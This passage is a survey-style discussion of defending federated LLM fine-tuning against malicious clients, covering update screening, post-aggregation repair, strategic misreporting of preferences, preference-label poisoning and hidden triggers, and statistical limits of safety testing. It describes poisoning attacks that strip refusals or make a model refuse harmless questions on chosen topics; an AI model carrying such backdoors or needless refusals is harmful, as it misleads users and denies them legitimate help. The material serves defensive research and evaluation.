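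Timing may also have contributed. Ye and colleagues compared updates in round 100, the last round. Tao and colleagues trained their classifier on updates from the first ten rounds. They found that the step-level and client-level versions lost precision as training went on, because the learning rate fell and the shared model changed, so they stopped updating clients' scores in those versions after round 20. The shadow adapter avoids this problem because its learning rate is fixed and it is separate from the shared model.

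*Safe-FedLLM* includes charts in which honest and malicious updates form separate clusters. These charts are weak evidence because they were made with linear discriminant analysis, which uses the labels to find a projection that separates the groups. The detection rates during training are more convincing. With 20 or 30 percent malicious clients, the shadow-level version flagged every malicious step and no honest one.

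The step-level version made more mistakes. With 20 percent malicious clients and set A, it caught 97 percent of malicious steps but also flagged 15 percent of honest ones, so about a third of its alarms were false. If only 1 percent of the steps were malicious, 94 percent of the alarms would be false at the same error rates. Most real consortia will probably have few attackers or none, so false alarms matter more for them than one would expect from the experiments.

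### Whether the classifier would recognise a new attack

Tao and colleagues excluded overlapping examples, but they trained the classifier on the same datasets that the simulated attackers later used. Its near-perfect scores therefore show that it recognises new examples from those datasets, but not whether it would recognise an attack that used a different kind of harmful data. The classifier also transfers poorly between language models, so the server has to train a new one whenever the base model changes.

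It's also unclear what the classifier detects. The honest clients trained on general conversations and the malicious ones on harmful questions, so a classifier that detected only the subject of the training data could have scored just as well. Such a classifier might flag the tutoring company for practising refusals on harmful questions, or the pharmacists' supplier for answering questions about lethal doses. A better test would include an honest client that trains on the attackers' questions with safe answers.

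Ma, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Safe-FCL*, tested these defences under changing conditions. Ten clients, three of them malicious, trained Llama-3.1-8B on four safety topics in turn, including privacy and digital security, with 100 rounds for each. The data for every topic contained seven harmless examples for every three harmful ones. After each topic, a judge model tested the combined model on all the topics so far:

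| Average judged safety | After topic 1 | After topic 2 | After topic 3 | After topic 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | 41.3% | 59.4% | 42.9% | 52.6% |
| *Safe-FedLLM*, step-level | 85.3% | 93.5% | 53.1% | 93.7% |
| *Safe-FedLLM*, client-level | 57.6% | 71.7% | 47.5% | 74.9% |
| *Safe-FedLLM*, shadow-level | 48.3% | 95.1% | 83.4% | 95.3% |
| *Safe-FCL* | 92.3% | 96.6% | 87.6% | 96.0% |

The shadow-level version, which had been almost flawless in its developers' own tests, was only 7 points better than FedAvg after the first topic. The step-level version fell by 40 points between the second and third topics and then recovered. A consortium that released its model when the score was low would have released an unsafe one, even though both versions look reliable in the final column.

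*Safe-FCL* was more stable. It updates its classifier for each new topic while blocking changes to the features that mattered for earlier ones. It also compares each part of a client's update with the usual size and direction of such updates, and multiplies that part by

e^(−λ(1 − s)D)

D measures how unusual the part is, s is the client's safety score from the classifier (between 0 and 1), and λ sets the strictness. With λ = 1, D = 2 and s = 0.5, the part keeps 37 percent of its influence. If s = 1, the part keeps all of its influence, however unusual it is. This treats the tutoring company better than a rule that penalises every outlier.

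Ma and colleagues still needed labelled updates from malicious clients for each topic before they could update the classifier. A real server doesn't have these, so it would have to guess what the next attack will look like and simulate it.

### What the server has to take on trust

The shadow-level version relies on clients to test themselves. The server scores the shadow adapter but averages the main one, and the method does not verify that a client trained both on the same data. Ma and colleagues also calculate their safety score from a separate training run, not from the update the server averages. The step-level version relies on clients to report every intermediate step truthfully. Only the client-level version scores the update that the server averages, and it was the weakest of the three in several tests.

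Tao and colleagues acknowledge that every client must also start its adapter from the same random seed that the server used to train the classifier, which they expect to be hard to guarantee in practice. An organisation could allow an audit of its training software, but the operator of a federation of phones would have little way to check. The shadow adapter raised the graphics memory needed for training from 21 to 41 gigabytes, but added only five minutes to a run of about two and a half hours. All these methods need access to individual clients' updates, so they don't work with secure aggregation, which reveals only the combined result.

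Some defences from 2026 don't need labelled examples. In *Byzantine-Resilient Federated Large Language Model via Hypergraph Message Passing*, Li, Cai and colleagues (2026) have the server link related updates in a network and train a model to spot those that don't fit with the rest. Across two collections of news articles and questions, their method improved accuracy by 1.2 percent over existing defences. *FedLNS* (2026) looks for signs of manipulation in the model's normalisation layers, which keep its internal values in a stable range. When 40 percent of clients were malicious, perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts text) rose by 3 percent with FedLNS and 28 percent with FedAvg.

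Neither result measures whether a model refuses harmful requests. A model can sort news articles correctly and predict text well but still explain how to poison someone. The defences may work against attacks that make a model less accurate or less coherent, but a consortium concerned about harmful answers can't conclude much from these results.

Other defences filter the data before training. *ProtegoFed* (2026) addresses backdoors whose poisoned examples are scattered across so many clients that excluding every affected client would waste a lot of good data. It uses information from the whole federation because one client's data may not be enough to identify the poison. *FedDetox* cites evidence that poisoning just 0.5 percent of the data can corrupt DPO training, which suggests that even the few poisoned examples a filter misses can matter. Client-side filtering also depends on each client's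 willingness to filter, so it suits careless clients better than malicious ones.

### Repairing the model after aggregation

The server can also accept that it may not find the attackers. Ye and colleagues let the attack run for all 100 rounds and then trained the combined adapter for another 500 steps on 1,000 examples of their own. These included harmful requests with safe answers and ordinary requests with helpful ones. They compared three sources for the examples, again with LMSYS-Chat as the honest data:

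| Source of repair examples | Judged safety, set A | Judged safety, set B | Helpfulness, set A | Helpfulness, set B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No repair | 26.0% | 11.4% | 4.14 | 4.19 |
| Existing datasets | 44.2% | 34.3% | 4.11 | 4.19 |
| Another language model | 84.2% | 83.1% | 4.23 | 4.18 |
| The damaged model itself | 72.9% | 72.7% | 3.73 | 3.89 |

Examples from another language model worked best and didn't reduce helpfulness. The damaged model could also largely repair itself when its instructions included a reminder that a request was dangerous, though it became somewhat less helpful. This fits the earlier finding that training on harmless data often leaves a model able to refuse even when it no longer does.

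The repair also worked with 50 and 100 clients, and when attackers made up 10 to 40 percent of the federation. The aggregation rule the server had used before made little difference. After repair, the judged safety rate was between 82 and 88 percent for FedAvg and all six robust rules.

When WildChat was the honest data, repairing the model with examples from another language model raised its judged safety rate from 12 to 82 percent after the attack with set A, but lowered its helpfulness score from 4.54 to 4.33. For set B, safety rose from 6 to 73 percent and helpfulness fell from 4.40 to 4.13. The model had scored 4.75 for helpfulness without any attack, so the paper's statement that the repair doesn't compromise helpfulness is too strong.

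The repaired model scored 84 percent, higher than the 66 percent of the model that nobody had attacked. The repair is ordinary safety training, which helps unattacked models too, so the higher score doesn't mean that it did more than remove the damage. In the WildChat federation without attackers, the same training raised judged safety from 43 to 75 percent and lowered helpfulness from 4.75 to 4.24. The phrase search also gives the opposite ranking, with the repaired LMSYS-Chat model refusing 77 percent of harmful requests after the attack with set A and the unattacked one refusing 83 percent. The repaired model may have learned to decline in other words, which the judge would detect but the search would miss.

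Li, Ngai and colleagues found a larger loss of accuracy after repair. In the experiment where the attackers left after five rounds, they later added clients that trained only on harmless conversations. Harmful-answer rates fell below 10 percent within four rounds, but Llama-3.2-3B lost up to 3 points of accuracy on medical questions, the task it was being trained on, and about 20 points on mathematics. *Poison Once, Refuse Forever* warns of this kind of forgetting when a server retrains on safety data alone, because the server doesn't have the clients' data to maintain the skills they trained. Ye and colleagues included ordinary examples in their repair, which probably helped to prevent forgetting, although the models and training settings also differed. A consortium could ask each client for a few hundred examples that it is willing to share and mix them into the repair data.

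More safety training can't undo every attack. *Poison Once, Refuse Forever* shows that malicious clients can also teach a model to refuse requests about a chosen topic. Such a model looks safer on a refusal test, and repair data full of refusals might make the over-refusal worse.

### Choosing between screening and repair

Screening with the shadow-level version of *Safe-FedLLM* restored judged safety to 77 percent. Repairing the combined model by training it on examples from another language model restored it to 84 percent. However, these figures come from different models with different starting points. The table compares each defence with its own baselines, using 30 percent malicious clients and set A.

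| Defence and honest data | Safety without attack | Safety under attack | Safety with defence | Helpfulness (same order) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Screening, LMSYS-Chat | 76% | 15% | 77% | 2.72, 3.18, 3.20 |
| Screening, WildChat | 54% | 8% | 51% | 4.17, 3.95, 4.10 |
| Repair, LMSYS-Chat | 66% | 26% | 84% | 4.19, 4.14, 4.23 |
| Repair, WildChat | 43% | 12% | 82% | 4.75, 4.54, 4.33 |

Screening restores the model's safety to about the level that honest clients alone would have reached, which is only 54 percent with WildChat data. Repair, unlike screening, can add safety that the honest clients' training did not provide, and it gave similar results whatever level the model started from.

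Screening reduced helpfulness only slightly in these tests, but the measurements are rough. For example, the LMSYS-Chat model scored half a point lower without an attack than with one, although an attack is unlikely to make a model more helpful. The step-level version may have reduced helpfulness with WildChat data, where it scored only 3.02, more than a point below the model without an attack.

Repair is the better choice if a consortium can implement only one of the two. It needs no cooperation from the clients, no labelled attacks and no access to individual updates, so it also works with secure aggregation. But it doesn't identify who caused the damage. If the attackers are still in the federation when training resumes, the server will have to repair the model again. Even an imperfect classifier can at least flag clients to investigate.

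Choosing the repair data also reopens the clients' disagreement about safety. After the clients have negotiated their shares and weights, whoever writes the 1,000 examples still decides what the final model will refuse. If the server's examples include refusals of questions about paracetamol doses, the pharmacists' supplier loses the full answers it wanted, even though it sent no poisoned updates. The three organisations should therefore agree on the repair examples before training starts and limit them to requests that all of them want the assistant to refuse.

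## Guarding against clients that misreport their preferences

A client can follow every step of the protocol and still mislead the server about its preferences. It does this to get a compromise closer to those preferences or an advantage over other clients, not to ruin the model. *Incentivizing Honesty among Competitors in Collaborative Learning and Optimization* (2023) attributes this kind of manipulation to competition rather than malice. *Incentivizing Truthful Collaboration in Heterogeneous Federated Learning* (2024) shows that even clients who aren't competing, and care only about their own accuracy, can gain by manipulating their updates as long as their data differ.

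### Why exaggeration pays

In the one-parameter model with a = 1, a lower x is safer. A cautious client wants x = 0.1 and a more permissive one wants 0.4, which correspond to safety weights of 0.9 and 0.6. If both are honest, the average is 0.25, within the limit of 0.3. But the permissive client can get 0.4 by asking for 0.7, because (0.1 + 0.7)/2 = 0.4. If the cautious client responds by asking for 0, the permissive one asks for 0.8, and the result is 0.4 again. The cautious client can't go any lower, so the model exceeds the limit it would have met if both had been honest.

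*Faithful Edge Federated Learning* (2021) describes how a client can also multiply the gradients it sends by a constant. With one local step per round, the permissive client could move x from 0.25 to 0.325 by tripling its gradients. Larger multiples bring x closer to 0.4 but never past it, so in the limit the client gets the model it would have trained alone.

When there are several aims, a client can gain by lying about one it doesn't care about. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with two raters, treated here as clients, and two aims, labelled here "completeness" and "caution". Answer A scores 0.5 on both, while answer B scores 0.75 for completeness and 0 for caution. The first client values only completeness and the second only caution, so A wins by a total of 1.0 to 0.75. If the first client pretends to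 dislike caution as much as it likes completeness, its reported score for A drops to 0, and B wins by 0.75 to 0.5. The first client's real benefit rises from 0.5 to 0.75, and the second's falls from 0.5 to 0.

### Rules that reward complaints

Because APPA favours clients that have been dissatisfied, a client can gain influence by understating its scores. Suppose two clients each have a running score of 0.8 and so a weight of 0.5. If one starts reporting scores of 0.6, its weight rises to 0.60 after one round and 0.79 after five, and eventually approaches 0.88. The client can do this without changing its ranking of the answers by subtracting the same amount from every score.

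The false scores can also switch on the adaptive rule, because reports of 0.8 and 0.6 lower the Fairness Index from 1 to 0.98, below the threshold of 0.99. All these figures are calculated from the formulas that Srewa and colleagues published, not measured in an actual attack. In their experiments, a fixed predictor produced every group's scores, so no group could misreport.

Clients can manipulate FedMOA in a similar way, because reporting a lower accuracy weight gives a client more influence. If ten clients in a task group all report 0.5, each has 10 percent of the influence. If one of them reports 0.2 instead, its share rises to 69 percent, and if it reports 0.1, to more than 99 percent. These figures, too, are calculated from the formula published by Wang and colleagues, not observed. The server could measure each model's accuracy itself, but it would then need validation data, which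 FedMOA was meant to avoid.

### How much false preference data it takes

Clients that supply comparisons between answers can misreport by marking the worse answer as better. The main experiments on this used pooled data, not federations. *RLHFPoison* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2023) reversed 5 percent of the labels in a safety dataset so that the reward model would favour long answers. A 7-billion-parameter model trained with that reward model wrote longer answers than an unaffected one on 73 percent of prompts. The reward model's accuracy at picking the safer answer fell only from 69.9 to 69.0 percent, but the share of harmful answers rose from 7.4 to 9.9 percent. A company that charges by the length of an answer would have a motive to reverse labels in this way.

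In *Best-of-Venom*, Baumgärtner, Gao and colleagues (2024) added comparisons that favoured praise or criticism of a chosen name, such as Coca-Cola or Pfizer, so that they made up 1 to 5 percent of the data. In 80 to 95 percent of cases on average, the reward models then ranked an answer with the planted opinion above the one people had originally preferred. Their accuracy on ordinary comparisons stayed the same, so a routine accuracy check would have missed the change. Training the reward model and the language model on separate data made the attack less effective.

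A single client can easily supply this much false data. The tutoring company, the smallest of the three organisations, has 10 percent of the examples and would reach 5 percent by misreporting half of its comparisons. Even smaller percentages can be enough, since *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment* (2025) presents a way to reduce the number of flipped labels that existing attacks need.

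Much of the analysis of DPO is theoretical. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026) proves that, in a simplified model, each reversed label shifts the gradient by a fixed amount at any stage of training. *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences* (Nika, Nöther and colleagues, 2025) derives bounds on how many false comparisons an attacker needs. Its results suggest that when the attacker wants a very different model, a model trained with DPO stays closer to its starting point than one trained with RLHF. This offers little protection against a client that wants only a moderate shift.

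Versions of DPO that tolerate random labelling errors can still fail against deliberate ones, according to *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026). One such version assumes that errors are independent, which may be true of careless raters but not of a client that mislabels on purpose.

### Models that refuse too much

*Poison Once, Refuse Forever* measured how far malicious clients can push a shared model towards refusing harmless requests on a chosen topic. When one of ten clients training Llama2-7B was malicious, the model refused 59 to 66 percent of harmless requests about the chosen topics (men, the Democratic Party, gamers and lawyers), depending on the form of the attack. It refused fewer than 10 percent of other harmless requests.

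With two malicious clients, the model refused 95 to 98 percent of requests about the Democratic Party. Its safety score was 90 to 92.5, compared with 95 without an attack, and its helpfulness score hardly changed. A consortium that checked only general safety and helpfulness would probably have released it. Krum and three newer defences left the refusal rate between 91 and 97 percent. The malicious updates were closer to the previous shared model than the honest ones were, perhaps because an aligned model can already refuse requests and needs to change little. A server that removes outliers is therefore more likely to remove an honest client than a malicious one.

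Poisoning a model to refuse questions harms people who need answers. In a separate, non-federated experiment, a medical chatbot refused 23 percent of questions from patients of one ethnic group after an attacker poisoned 1 percent of the data used to train the model's adapter. In the consortium, a competitor of the pharmacists' supplier could make the assistant refuse questions about doses and present the refusals as caution.

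### Why no rule is immune

The three organisations' scores for the paracetamol answers give these rankings:

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tutoring company | Refusal | Full answer | Harmful answer |
| Pharmacists' supplier | Full answer | Harmful answer | Refusal |
| Telephone company | Harmful answer | Refusal | Full answer |

Suppose the server holds a vote between the full answer and the refusal, then a second vote between the winner and the harmful answer. If every client votes honestly, the refusal wins the first vote but loses the second, so the tutoring company gets its last choice, the harmful answer. If the company misreports its preference and votes for the full answer in the first round, the full answer wins both votes. Misreporting can therefore sometimes make the model safer.

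Another voting rule would prevent this particular lie but make others worthwhile. This follows from the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, which Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved separately in the 1970s. It applies to any rule that picks a single winner without using chance, lets every client rank the alternatives in any order, and allows at least three alternatives to win. Such a rule either has a dictator, a client who always gets their favourite among the alternatives that can win, or isn't strategyproof, which means that some client can sometimes gain by misreporting.

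Kleine Buening and colleagues use the theorem to show that, in RLHF with k raters, any strategyproof method achieves at most 1/k of the best possible average reward in the worst case. With three clients, that limit is one third, and more data would not raise it. The worst case is extreme, for example a dictator whose preferences are the opposite of everyone else's. The remedies below avoid it by giving up one of the theorem's conditions.

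### Medians

Taking the median of clients' requests is strategyproof if they are choosing a point on a line and each likes a setting less the further it is from its favourite. With a = 4, the three organisations' preferred settings are 0.11, 0.27 and 0.47. If the server averages the requests, the pharmacists' supplier can ask for 1 and raise x from 0.28 to 0.46, close to its preferred 0.47. The median stays at 0.27 whether the supplier asks for 0.47 or 1. The telephone company already gets its preferred setting under the median, so it can't gain by changing its request.

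The drawback is that the median does not depend on how far the other clients are from it. If the supplier really needed 0.9, the result would still be 0.27.

Jia (2026), in *Strategyproof Aggregation in Euclidean Spaces*, recounts a theorem by the economist Hervé Moulin about which rules of this kind are possible. Suppose that clients report only their favourite setting, and that the rule is strategyproof, treats all clients alike and never picks a setting when another would be better for all of them. The rule must then be the median of the clients' reports and some fixed "phantom" reports. A consortium can use the phantoms to favour safety. Two phantom reports of 0.2 would lower the three organisations' result to 0.20, and two of 0 would lower it to 0.11, the safest setting that any client requested. With phantoms of 0, no client could gain by lying, but any one of them could force the model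 to be as unhelpful as possible.

With several aims, the server can take the median weight for each. Jia proves that for at least three participants, no other strategyproof rule that treats everyone alike has a better worst case. The total distance from the chosen point to the participants' favourite points is at most about 55 percent more than the minimum. But the weights have to add up to 1, and their medians may not. For the three organisations, the medians are 0.2 for harmlessness, 0.3 for helpfulness and 0.1 for brevity, a total of 0.6. The server could rescale the medians to add up to 1, but Jia's proof does not cover rescaling.

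Taking the median of the safety weights that clients report also achieves nothing if clients then train with different weights, so the server has to do the training or check it. Taking the median of the model's parameters is no substitute, because clients don't have a preferred value for each parameter.

Kleine Buening and colleagues apply the median to RLHF. The server estimates each client's reward function from its comparisons and takes the median of each coefficient across clients. It then allows for uncertainty in the estimates by picking the model that does best under the least favourable values consistent with the data. A client can still gain a little by misreporting, and halving that gain takes about four times as many comparisons. One part of the loss in average reward shrinks only as the number of clients grows, so three clients can't remove it by collecting more data.

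The guarantee assumes that rewards are linear and that the model can reach every combination of feature values. If the features are helpfulness and harmlessness, this means some model can maximize both at once, in which case the clients would have little to disagree about.

### Votes on pairs of answers

The server can also ask clients only which of two answers they prefer, so they can't exaggerate how strongly they feel. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez et al., 2026) proves that settling each pair by a vote is strategyproof if clients' preferences are linear in a fixed set of features. Picking a client at random for each question and following its choice is also strategyproof.

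Ignoring how strongly clients feel can be dangerous. In a vote between the refusal and the harmful answer, the harmful answer wins two to one. The telephone company prefers it by only 0.01 points, but its vote counts as much as that of the tutoring company, which prefers the refusal by 0.39. If the server followed a random client instead, it would pick the harmful answer two times out of three. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that the random rule's loss can be arbitrarily large when a minority feels strongly and the majority weakly prefers the opposite. They found only limited losses on four real datasets, including one with 2,387 people who compared chatbot answers, but a consortium of three could easily have such a split.

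Their result covers a model that chooses between two answers at a time. When a reward model uses the same labels to rank many answers, it in effect counts votes by the Borda method, which gives each answer points according to its place in each voter's ranking. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) notes that raters can have a reason to misreport once they understand the rule. The organisations in a consortium will understand it, because they negotiate it themselves.

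### Caps and audits

A cap limits what a client can gain by lying but doesn't remove the incentive. If the two clients in the first example could only request settings between 0 and 0.5, the permissive one would ask for 0.5 and the result would be 0.30 instead of 0.40. Under APPA, a maximum weight of 0.6 would keep the client that understated its scores from reaching 0.88. But a client that really wants an extreme setting can't ask for it, and one that the model serves very badly gets less help. Caps are the easiest to add to existing systems because the server only has to limit a number it already uses.

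Audits are meant to detect misreporting directly. *Users as Annotators* (2025) proposes giving raters pairs of answers from two models, one known to be better than the other, and giving less weight to raters who often prefer the worse model's answers. A consortium could similarly include test questions that every client has agreed the model should refuse. This works better against careless clients than strategic ones, since a client that recognises the test questions can answer them honestly and misreport its preferences on the rest. It also can't settle the paracetamol question, which has no agreed answer.

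The server can guard better against misreporting by comparing a client's reports with other evidence. When clients return models, it can test each one on held-out prompts and ask for an explanation if a client that claims a high safety weight returns a model that rarely refuses. Like screening for poisoned updates, this rules out secure aggregation, because the server must see each client's model. When clients return scores, the server can send out some old answers again. A client that now scores them 0.2 lower than before has changed either its standards or how honestly it reports them, but a client that has understated its scores since the first round will pass this check.

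## Testing the combined model before release

A consortium can limit drift, set weight floors and screen updates, but it can only tell whether these measures worked by testing the combined model. The prompts, judge and sampling settings should stay the same throughout, as in the small trial described earlier.

### What to test, and when

Testing starts with the shared model before round one, which gives a baseline for every later score. In each round, the server tests the copies that clients return, if it can see them, and then the combined model. At the end, each client's own version needs testing with any tuning, instructions or filters the client has added, because that is the version its users will talk to. With three clients, 100 rounds and 520 prompts per test, testing during training produces 208,000 answers. If that is too many, the server can test the clients' copies only every tenth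 round.

Testing only the first and last versions would miss a temporary collapse like the one Ma and colleagues saw with the step-level variant of *Safe-FedLLM*. On physical safety alone, the share of safe answers fell from 96 to 43 percent and then recovered to 94.

The pattern of scores helps to narrow down the cause of a loss:

| Likely cause | Clients' copies | Combined model | How to check |
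|---|---|---|---|
| Client drift | Move apart in line with the clients' objective weights | Less safe than joint training would make it | Use fewer local steps per round and see if the loss shrinks |
| Harmless data weakening refusals | Most lose safety, even those of cautious clients | Usually loses safety over many rounds | Add safety examples to local training |
| Poisoning | One or a few lose far more safety than the rest, but do well on ordinary tasks | Gets worse after rounds that include those clients | Leave those clients out and retrain |
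| Noise | Different copies lose safety in different runs | Goes up and down | Repeat with new random seeds |

These causes can overlap, and a careless client with toxic data produces the same pattern as a poisoner. Under secure aggregation, the server can't test the copies, but it still has a record of which clients took part in each round. If only some clients take part each time, it can check whether the score tends to drop after rounds that include a particular client.

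### Why safety measures disagree

Ye and colleagues scored one attack-free federated model's answers to AdvBench in two ways. A software search for refusal phrases counted 79 percent of the answers as safe, while a safety classifier counted 43 percent. At least 186 of the 520 answers must therefore have contained a refusal phrase and still been classified as unsafe. This can happen because phrase searches check an answer's format and so miss harmful answers that open with a warning, as *SoK* (2025), a review of attacks and defences for language models, explains.

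Safety classifiers also make mistakes. Vishnubhotla and colleagues trained a Qwen model on multiple-choice science questions, after which it answered many safety prompts with a single letter. Llama Guard 3 judged many of these answers unsafe, although a letter such as "C" is harmless. A client whose data uses a narrow answer format could therefore seem to have made the model unsafe when it had actually damaged the model's ability to write sentences. The researchers recommend measuring perplexity alongside safety to catch this.

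Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as Attack Success?*, applied eight automatic judges to the same 1,040 answers. The answers came from two Llama models under an attack designed to break their refusals. One of the researchers also labelled every answer by hand and found 48 harmful ones. The results for four of the judges were:

| Judge | Measured harmful-answer rate | Harmful answers missed (of 48) | Other answers flagged (of 992) |
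|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal phrases | 6.5% | 7 | 27 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 6.3% | 3 | 20 |
| HarmBench classifier | 3.2% | 21 | 6 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 5.6% | 35 | 45 |

Hand labelling put the rate of harmful answers at 4.6 percent. OpenAI Moderation missed nearly three quarters of the harmful answers, but its rate was within a percentage point of this because it also flagged many harmless answers, including refusals that mentioned bombs. Which model looked safer even depended on the judge. The HarmBench classifier measured 4.4 percent for Llama-2 and 1.9 percent for Llama-3, while OpenAI Moderation measured 3.5 and 7.7 percent. The hand labels showed the two models to be about equal, but one person made those labels, so they are a reference point and may contain errors.

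Errors of this size can change whether a model passes a strict limit, such as 1 percent harmful answers. A judge that wrongly flags 2 percent of answers would fail a perfectly safe model. If a judge misses 21 of 48 harmful answers, it would measure a true rate of 1.5 percent as about 0.8 percent, and the model would pass despite exceeding the limit.

People therefore need to check some, but not all, of the answers. All eight judges agreed on 928 of the 1,040 answers, and 39 of the 48 harmful ones were among the remaining 112. A consortium could run two or three different kinds of judge and have people read every answer on which the judges disagree, plus a random sample of the rest. Wan and colleagues also recommend stating the criterion for harm in advance, since some judges count any answer that complies as harmful and others count only answers that could plausibly cause damage.

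Adding more judges and taking a majority vote offers limited reassurance because safety judges can often disagree. *Do Encoders Suffice?* (2026) reports an agreement score of about 0.23 among seven safety judges, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. A judge's verdicts can also depend on which version of a request it sees. *SoK* reports that the HarmBench classifier's verdicts on one set of jailbreak answers shifted by 71 to 87 percentage points depending on whether it saw the original harmful request or the disguised version.

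### How much chance affects the score

Fraser and colleagues measured how much safety scores vary when nothing important has changed. They trained Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B on two general datasets of 14,624 examples each, repeated every run with five random seeds, and saved the model after each of five passes through the data. They tested 150 saved models on SORRY-Bench, a set of 440 harmful requests, ten in each of 44 categories. The most extreme case was the spread from 73 to 82 percent mentioned earlier, which came from changing only the seed.

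Scores also varied when the researchers tested a single model five times, generally more after fine-tuning than before. One model's first answer to a request for abuse aimed at Asian students was a rebuke, but it wrote the abuse when it got the same request again. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) estimates that a test with one answer per prompt misclassifies 7.6 percent of prompts.

Randomness in training and randomness in the model's answers affect different decisions. Showing that one aggregation rule is safer than another requires several training runs for each rule. A release decision concerns one finished model, so other training seeds don't matter, but testers should collect several answers to each prompt at the settings users will have.

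The choice of prompts adds further uncertainty. If a model gives safe answers to a share p of n independent prompts, the 95 percent margin of error is roughly

1.96 · √(p(1 − p)/n)

Ye and colleagues measured 66 percent on 520 prompts in their other attack-free federation, with a margin of error of 4.1 points. If two models both score around 66 percent on that many prompts, the margin for the difference between them is about 5.8 points. It can be smaller if both models answer the same prompts and tend to fail on the same ones, but the testers then have to compare the answers prompt by prompt.

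Several published differences are smaller than this. With the first set of harmful data, Krum scored 27.9 percent and FedAvg 26.0 percent, a difference well within the noise. Krum's lead of 5.4 points with the second set is slightly larger than its margin of 4.2, but it is also weak evidence because it is the biggest of twelve such comparisons. Ma and colleagues report that their method beat the best rival by 0.64 points, or about 11 answers out of roughly 1,700, with a margin of around 1.4 points. Even without an attack, two runs of the same federation in *Safe-FedLLM* differed by 2.5 points on the phrase search. By contrast, repairing the combined model gained 58 points on the first set of harmful data, which is far too large to be chance.

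Repeating each prompt many times doesn't remove the uncertainty that comes from the choice of prompts. *New Report*, a February 2026 publication on evaluation statistics from the US standards agency NIST, distinguishes a model's accuracy on a fixed benchmark from its accuracy on all similar questions. A consortium needs the second to predict how the model will treat its users, and that estimate has a wider margin of error.

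A test needs more prompts to rule out a lower rate of harmful answers. If the true rate is 1 percent, the chance of seeing no harmful answers in n independent prompts is 0.99ⁿ, which falls below 5 percent at n = 299. So 299 prompts without a failure show with 95 percent confidence that the rate is at most 1 percent. A limit of 0.1 percent takes 2,995 prompts. At the same confidence, passing all 520 AdvBench prompts rules out rates above 0.57 percent. Kaur (2026) concludes in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* that benchmarks of this size are adequate for common kinds of harm but far too small for rare, catastrophic ones.

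These figures hold only if the prompts are independent. Ten rewordings each of 30 requests do not count as 300 independent prompts, because a model that refuses one version of a request will probably refuse the others.

### What averages and prompt tests miss

Ma and colleagues repeated their experiment with the topics in a different order. At the end of training, the federation using the client-level version of *Safe-FedLLM* gave safe answers to an average of 68 percent of harmful prompts. It scored 92 percent on privacy, 84 on digital security, 52 on deception and 45 on physical safety. Their own method averaged 91 percent but scored only 84 on physical safety, where unsafe answers were almost twice as common as they were on average.

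An average can hide poor results in one language in the same way. Suppose 95 percent of the test prompts are in English, with a harmful-answer rate of 0.5 percent, and 5 percent are in Polish, with a rate of 10 percent. The average is 0.98 percent, so the model meets a 1 percent limit. An average can also hide poor results for one client, especially a small one when the server weights the results by data size.

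Breaking the results down by group helps only if the judge works equally well in each one. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) found that language models were better at recognising violent content than unsafe financial advice, and that translating or paraphrasing an answer could change their verdicts. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) warns that tests may be biased towards harms that are easy to judge. The people who check the judge should therefore sample from each category and language.

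A hidden trigger is harder to find than a weak category. Let q₁ be the chance that one test prompt draws a harmful answer from an unsafe model, and q₀ the same chance for an acceptable model. According to Kaur's analysis, n clean answers multiply the odds that the model is unsafe by

((1 − q₁) / (1 − q₀))ⁿ

If no test prompt contains the trigger, a poisoned model behaves like a clean one. Then q₁ equals q₀, the expression is 1, and even a million clean answers do not change the odds that the model is poisoned.

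A skilled tester who searches for weaknesses can provide much stronger evidence than ordinary prompts. If the search would expose 90 percent of unsafe models and wrongly flag 10 percent of acceptable ones, a single clean result divides the odds that the model is unsafe by nine. In Kaur's example, where the unsafe model gives harmful answers 0.1 percent of the time and the acceptable one 0.05 percent, it would take about 4,400 clean answers to ordinary prompts to match that. These numbers are illustrative, and nobody knows how often a search would find a trigger planted by a client. A consortium that fears triggers should spend part of its testing budget on such searches and continue to screen the updates.

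### Testing for needless refusals

Fraser and colleagues point out that a model that refuses everything would get a perfect score on any test of harmful requests. Every harm test therefore needs to be paired with a test of harmless requests. XSTest has 250 safe prompts that resemble dangerous ones and 200 unsafe prompts for contrast. *ShallowDefend* (2026) reports its harm scores together with refusals on XSTest and a similar set of 340 prompts, all with 95 percent confidence intervals. *Membrane* (2026) uses equal numbers of harmful and harmless prompts.

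General tests won't reveal an attack like the one in *Poison Once, Refuse Forever*, which taught a model to refuse questions about a single topic. Each client should supply a few hundred harmless questions from its own field and test them on its final version of the model. The pharmacists' supplier would include questions about doses and drug interactions. Contested questions, such as how much paracetamol is dangerous, should go in a separate set because the clients never agreed on a correct answer.

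### Benchmarks for current models

AdvBench was the most reused dataset in the 76 papers that Wan and colleagues reviewed, so it is useful for comparison with earlier federated results. But it dates from 2023 and consists of direct harmful requests, which makes it too narrow for a release decision in 2026. SORRY-Bench and BeaverTails-Eval, which has 700 prompts in 14 risk categories, cover more kinds of harm. The verdict can still depend on the benchmark. In tests by Vishnubhotla and colleagues, mathematics training made Llama-3.1-8B safer according to SORRY-Bench but less safe according to another set of harmful prompts.

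Neither SORRY-Bench nor BeaverTails-Eval has enough prompts for a consortium to approve the combined model in even one category. SORRY-Bench has ten prompts per category, and a model that passes all ten could still have a failure rate as high as 26 percent, at 95 percent confidence. BeaverTails-Eval averages 50 prompts per category, which lowers that limit to about 6 percent. A consortium would have to add many prompts of its own.

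The consortium would also have to match its tests to what the assistant does. An assistant that holds long conversations needs tests in which the user leads up to a harmful request over several turns, like the 3,738 dialogues in *ShallowDefend*. If the assistant can use tools, the consortium should add an agent safety test such as AgentHarm.

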